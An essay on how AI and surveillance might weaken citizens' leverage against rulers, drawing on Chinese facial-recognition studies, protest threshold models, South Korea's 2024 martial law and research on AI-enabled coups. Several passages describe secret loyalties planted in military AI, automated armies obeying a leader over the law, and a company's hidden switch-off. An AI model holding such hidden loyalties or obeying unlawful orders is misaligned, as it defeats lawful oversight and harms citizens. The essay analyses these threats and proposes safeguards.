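
If half the workforce stays at home, output falls by 34 per cent when labour's share is 0.6, but by only 7 per cent when it is 0.1. The effect of a real strike also depends on who walks out, since a few hundred power engineers can do more damage than a million office workers.

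This leverage would disappear only if AI did most paid work, including manual work, and the state could tax the profits. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. The same researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would automate all occupations by 2116, so their answers depended heavily on whether they were asked about tasks or occupations.

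It is less certain that people who lose their economic importance will also lose their political power. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, though its democracy was already established. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies compete hard for their votes. But those votes count because officials tally them honestly and soldiers accept the result, and citizens without economic leverage would depend even more on officials and soldiers doing so.

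### Officials and soldiers who can refuse

Even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, as *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out. Suppose a plan to arrest opposition politicians needs 300 people, and each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing or warning somebody. If they decide independently,

chance that at least one refuses = 1 − 0.99^300

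which is about 95 per cent. With 20 people it is 18 per cent. Real officials influence one another, so these numbers are only a guide, but they show why a plot becomes safer as it needs fewer helpers.

80,000 Hours describes several ways that someone could gain control of an automated army. Its developers might openly train the AI systems to obey the head of state instead of the law. Someone at the company that built the systems might give them a secret loyalty, which the systems could pass on to later models. A rival with much better AI might hack them. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but elsewhere a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. A plotter might therefore need to automate only part of an army.

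That would still require a military to trust machines with armed operations in its own country and to accept a chain of command in which no person or program could refuse an unlawful order, and governments can decide against both.

AI can also reduce officials' discretion without replacing them. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes research by the sociologist Han Zhang on China's grid workers, who watch over households and settle disputes. The government long struggled to tell whether they were doing their rounds. Many now carry phones that track their movements, and must upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Zhang's team used 51,611 government contracts to identify the cities that had bought such systems, and found that protests fell significantly in those cities.

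A welfare agency could similarly monitor caseworkers who override its fraud software. If managers see every override and count it against the caseworker, fewer caseworkers will open a file to check whether the software was wrong. Zhang points out that monitoring staff costs less than monitoring the whole population and is more acceptable to the public, so it may meet little resistance.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

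Police can't arrest everyone in a large crowd, so people are safer in greater numbers. Facial recognition reduces that safety, because officers can identify participants from recordings and visit them at home later. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best direct evidence on whether the technology prevents unrest. It matched news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records. One police department had ordered a face-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

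Unrest led police and other security agencies to buy more facial-recognition AI. When a prefecture, an administrative area below a province, had one standard deviation more unrest than usual, its agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more of it in the next quarter. In the study's data, that is roughly 0.7 extra contracts for 18 extra incidents, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts a quarter. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to it.

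It is harder to find out whether the software then reduced unrest. Agencies buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which officials don't control. On a day when there is unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and poor visibility affect whether people in a given prefecture join in. The researchers used such conditions to predict unrest, then tested whether the same weather produced less of it where the police already had more AI. In simplified form,

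unrest = a × favourable weather + b × (favourable weather × AI already bought) + other factors

with every quantity in standard deviations from its average. They estimated a at 0.92 and b at −0.23. Where the police had an average amount of AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised it by 0.92 standard deviations. Where they had one standard deviation more AI, the same weather raised it by 0.69, which is a quarter less. The reduction was more than half where agencies had bought both AI and many cameras. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest.

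The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a 95 per cent range from almost nothing to about half. Prefectures with a lot of AI may also have differed in other ways, because the purchases, unlike the weather, were not a matter of chance. The researchers checked some of these differences. AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools had no detectable effect on unrest, so the result doesn't simply reflect local governments that were modern and well run.

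*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a 2026 conference paper, reached similar conclusions with different data. It used 8.2 million street photographs to map China's cameras and compared the map with the locations of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone reduced protest only within about 200 metres and may have pushed some of it a few streets away. The paper argues that a camera makes people avoid a particular place, while facial recognition lets the police find organisers before a protest grows.

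Beraja and colleagues also found that police departments hired significantly fewer officers a year after buying the AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. This finding comes closest to what the lost-leverage view predicts, since the police were controlling unrest with fewer new recruits on the street.

The results don't carry over directly to democracies. Only about a quarter of the recorded incidents were protests, and the rest were demands and threats. Most were local and did not endanger the government, and Beraja and colleagues don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Chinese police can also detain someone for planning a march, whereas in a democracy a court would normally stop the police, newspapers would report the detention and an opposition party would campaign on it.

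Democratic governments have the means to identify protesters. Karpa's *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* reports that American immigration agents scan faces with a phone app. They have also bought software that lets a user draw a circle around a protest on a map and see where the phones inside it go afterwards.

### How deterring one person could stop a protest

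A simple model shows why finding the right people could matter so much. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square who might start a riot, though the model applies equally to a peaceful protest. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 sees one protester and joins, the person with threshold 2 sees two and joins, and so on until all 100 are protesting.

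Now suppose a visit from the police makes the person with threshold 1 slightly more cautious, so that they want to see two others protest first. The first protester starts as before, but nobody else is willing to join just one person, so the protest ends with one participant. A reporter might conclude that the town was content, although 99 of its 100 residents feel as they did before.

In Granovetter's notation, r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, so

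r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The protest stops growing when the share willing to join is no larger than the share already there. If the police had visited somebody at random, the protest would have stopped at between 0 and 99 people, about 50 on average. To stop it at one person, the police had to know whom to visit, and software that combines faces, phone locations and messages could identify that person.

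A government could punish likely protest organisers without any law against protest. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026) warns of systems that would detect littering, jaywalking or any other minor offence and fine the person at once. Almost everyone breaks such rules occasionally, so a government could enforce them selectively against organisers.

This is an illustration of how targeted surveillance could work, and no evidence that it does. Real people don't have exact thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, added a little unpredictability to each person's decision:

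chance of joining = 1 / (1 + e^(0.2 × (threshold − number already protesting)))

After the police visit, two people have a threshold of 2. With one protester in the square, each now has a 45 per cent chance of joining anyway, so there is about a 70 per cent chance that at least one does. The protest will probably get past the gap. Macy and Evtushenko found that a small amount of randomness like this made outcomes much less sensitive to who happened to be in the group. It could even start protests that had no natural instigator, which may help explain why revolutions surprise governments.

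If real crowds behave like this, police would have to deter many people or make everyone a little more cautious. In the original model, if each of the 100 people needed to see one more protester than before, nobody would have a threshold of 0, so the protest would never start.

### Whether being watched keeps people quiet

General awareness of surveillance seems to make people slightly more cautious. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 Swiss internet users a notification and a news article on 19 occasions over six weeks. Each time, they randomly assigned each person a version that either mentioned the tracking of personal data or did not. For example, one version of an article covered a new abortion ban in some American states, while the other described women deleting period-tracking apps because the data might be used against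 them.

When people had read about tracking, their comfort with sharing an opinion online was 0.17 points lower on a five-point scale, and the odds that they felt comfortable searching for information on the topic were 13 per cent lower. These effects are small and may not have lasted, since people who saw more of the articles over the six weeks were not consistently less comfortable than people who saw fewer. But the articles only described tracking, often by companies, and readers faced no threat of punishment.

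Larger studies have found changes in behaviour. Festic and colleagues summarise research on the months after Snowden revealed the NSA's surveillance in June 2013. Visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects fell significantly, as did Google searches for sensitive terms across 41 countries. People who are afraid to look something up are less likely to learn what there is to object to, though not reading about a subject is very different from staying away from a march.

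Committed opponents may react differently. In Hong Kong, a survey before and after the national security law took effect found no direct effect on political expression on Facebook. Critics of the government feared the law more, but they also protected their privacy better and were more politically active. *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (Hager and Krakowski 2022) found that communities in communist Poland with more exposure to secret police officers had more protests but less sabotage. This result deserves some caution because Hager and Krakowski (2024) corrected three errors in the article.

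Polish secret police officers were people, and their neighbours could resent them. If software reduces trust in a government less than informers do, as the Chinese research suggested, it may deter people without making them as angry.

Protesters also can't count on everyone else to defend them. In late 2022 Karpa and Michael Rochlitz asked 1,000 Americans about a government system that would combine facial recognition, video and official databases. Of those who read that it could identify people at an unauthorised protest, 41 per cent approved. Approval ranged from 33 per cent among people under 30 to 51 per cent among those over 60. The word "unauthorised" probably raised approval, and liberals and conservatives may have pictured different protests.

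### South Korea's night of martial law

At about 10.30 pm on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television. His military commander banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's, and put the media under military control. But the constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand it, so the outcome depended on whether 151 of them could meet before the army stopped them.

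Thousands of people hurried to the Assembly. Police blocked the gates, so some members, including the 67-year-old speaker, climbed the fence. People stood in front of military vehicles outside while staff in the building piled furniture against the doors and sprayed fire extinguishers at soldiers who had broken in through the windows. At about 1 am all 190 members present voted to end martial law, and before dawn Yoon agreed to lift it.

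The soldiers could have prevented the vote if they had tried harder. Officers who controlled the airspace over central Seoul held up the special forces' helicopters because nobody would explain the flight's purpose. A colonel testified that he received an order to drag members out, and that he told the troops following him to wait on the far side of a bridge. The head of the special forces testified that Yoon himself told him to break down the doors, and that he did not do so. Yoon denied giving such an order.

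The Assembly's first attempt to impeach Yoon failed because most of his party stayed away. Huge crowds demonstrated over the following week, and on 14 December the Assembly impeached him with 204 votes, four more than it needed. At least 12 members of his own party voted against him. When the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, it said the Assembly had been able to act quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

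Automation could have removed several of these obstacles. If a computer had cleared military flights automatically, no one would have asked what the helicopters were for. Phone tracking and face search could have found members on their way to the Assembly, and the security services had sought the locations of leading politicians that night. Armed drones or robots trained to obey the president would not have waited at a bridge. Speed would also have mattered, because the members had only about two and a half hours to gather and vote.

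With an AI force that obeyed him completely, Yoon might have ignored the constitutional rule, and members of his own party would have had more reason to be afraid. AI still could not have removed the rule or made his party support him. Machines could also be trained to follow the constitution. Such machines would not have obeyed an order to enter the Assembly, so his attempt would have failed even if the colonel had been fully committed.

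South Koreans also had a quick legal remedy and vivid memories of military rule, so a crowd elsewhere might achieve less. One night is too little evidence to tell whether the crowd or the soldiers mattered more. They affected each other, since soldiers can more easily carry out an order half-heartedly when people are in their way.

### How often nonviolent campaigns succeed

South Korea's outcome fits a wider pattern. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to bring down a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent, partly because nonviolent campaigns attract more people from more parts of society, and soldiers are less willing to attack a crowd that may include their relatives.

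Chenoweth also found that hardly any campaign failed once 3.5 per cent of the population had taken an active part in its largest event. In South Korea that would be about 1.8 million people. But this pattern comes from a century when rulers needed the protesters' work and the obedience of their relatives. If the lost-leverage view is right, a campaign in an automated country could draw the same share of the population and still fail.

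Nonviolent campaigns have already become less likely to succeed. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34 per cent had succeeded since 2010. That decline coincided with the spread of digital surveillance, and USIP's *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (2021) describes how the two might be connected. Digital tools make it easier for the state to monitor public life and leave protesters fewer chances to win over people loyal to the regime.

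Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the campaigns themselves. At their peak, campaigns involved an average of 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3 per cent after 2010, and they came to rely more on street demonstrations and less on strikes and other kinds of noncooperation. The success rate of violent campaigns also fell, to about 8 per cent, so governments may have become better at defeating opponents of every kind. These figures don't separate the effect of AI from that of other causes. Most of the campaigns also took place outside democracies, and they had much larger aims than getting a city to remove its cameras.

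### How people could keep their leverage

AI may also strengthen the public. Hadshar told Qureshi that if AI tools help large numbers of people coordinate easily, the majority might become more powerful than it has ever been. In Granovetter's square, the protest stalled after the police visit because people could see only who had already joined. Suppose instead that each person privately entered into an app the minimum number of others who would have to come for them to come too. The app could calculate that all 100 conditions can be met at once and notify everyone to come, even though nobody has a threshold of 1.

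The app would also hold a list of the people the police most want to find. Hadshar makes a similar point about such tools in general, which could also help people plotting a coup to coordinate. *When Visibility Becomes a Liability*, from oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, describes protesters adapting to surveillance by making themselves harder to identify. That protects individuals, but it may make a movement look smaller than it is to people who are waiting to see others join before they do.

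Citizens can also use records to watch officials. Searches of a license-plate-reader network leave a log, and an audit in Mountain View revealed that federal agencies had accessed the city's data. An officer who watched a suspect from a parked car left no such record. But logs restrain officials only if someone outside the agency can read them, and that depends more on law than on technology.

Another reply to the lost-leverage argument is that rulers will still need people for a long time, which China's experience partly supports. SSRC's *Under Watchful Eyes* reports that having more human agents made complaints much less likely to grow into unrest, while having more cameras did not. The agents know their neighbours' worries and can reassure them or promise help. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) argues that other autocracies won't match China's surveillance just by buying its equipment,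 because they lack the Communist Party's organisation.

This evidence concerns cameras and the software of the past decade, but AI that can hold a persuasive conversation might take over some of the agents' work. Even if rulers still need skilled people, they may need far fewer of them, and a few thousand well-paid engineers are easier to reward, watch or replace than an army of conscripts. Anthropic showed that a supplier can refuse to drop its conditions, but the Pentagon responded by starting to remove the company's software.

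Kulveit and colleagues doubt that societies will be able to stop the process just because it is gradual, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. A government that keeps humans in charge of its army or economy may fall behind rivals that don't, and companies that profit from automation can spend their profits on political influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is questionable because people still have influence during the transition and could use it to interrupt the progress. American voters have already blocked or restricted data centres in dozens of local ballots, although mostly for other reasons.

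Legislators could also adopt safeguards while soldiers and officials can still refuse orders. *AI-enabled coups* recommends that military AI follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, that independent experts check models for secret loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the most capable systems. Hadshar would also give several branches of government access to the best AI, so that a court or legislature could examine the executive's plans as quickly as the executive makes them. These measures don't depend on mass protest, but politicians would have to limit a power they may soon hold themselves.

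Some of these safeguards work against each other. Hadshar gives the example of a well-meaning company that secretly gives itself a way to switch off its systems if a government uses them to seize power. An audit that removed every secret loyalty would make it harder for the company to stage a coup, but it would also remove that last check on the government. Strict government oversight of AI companies has the same drawback, because it gives more control to the officials the public may one day need to resist.
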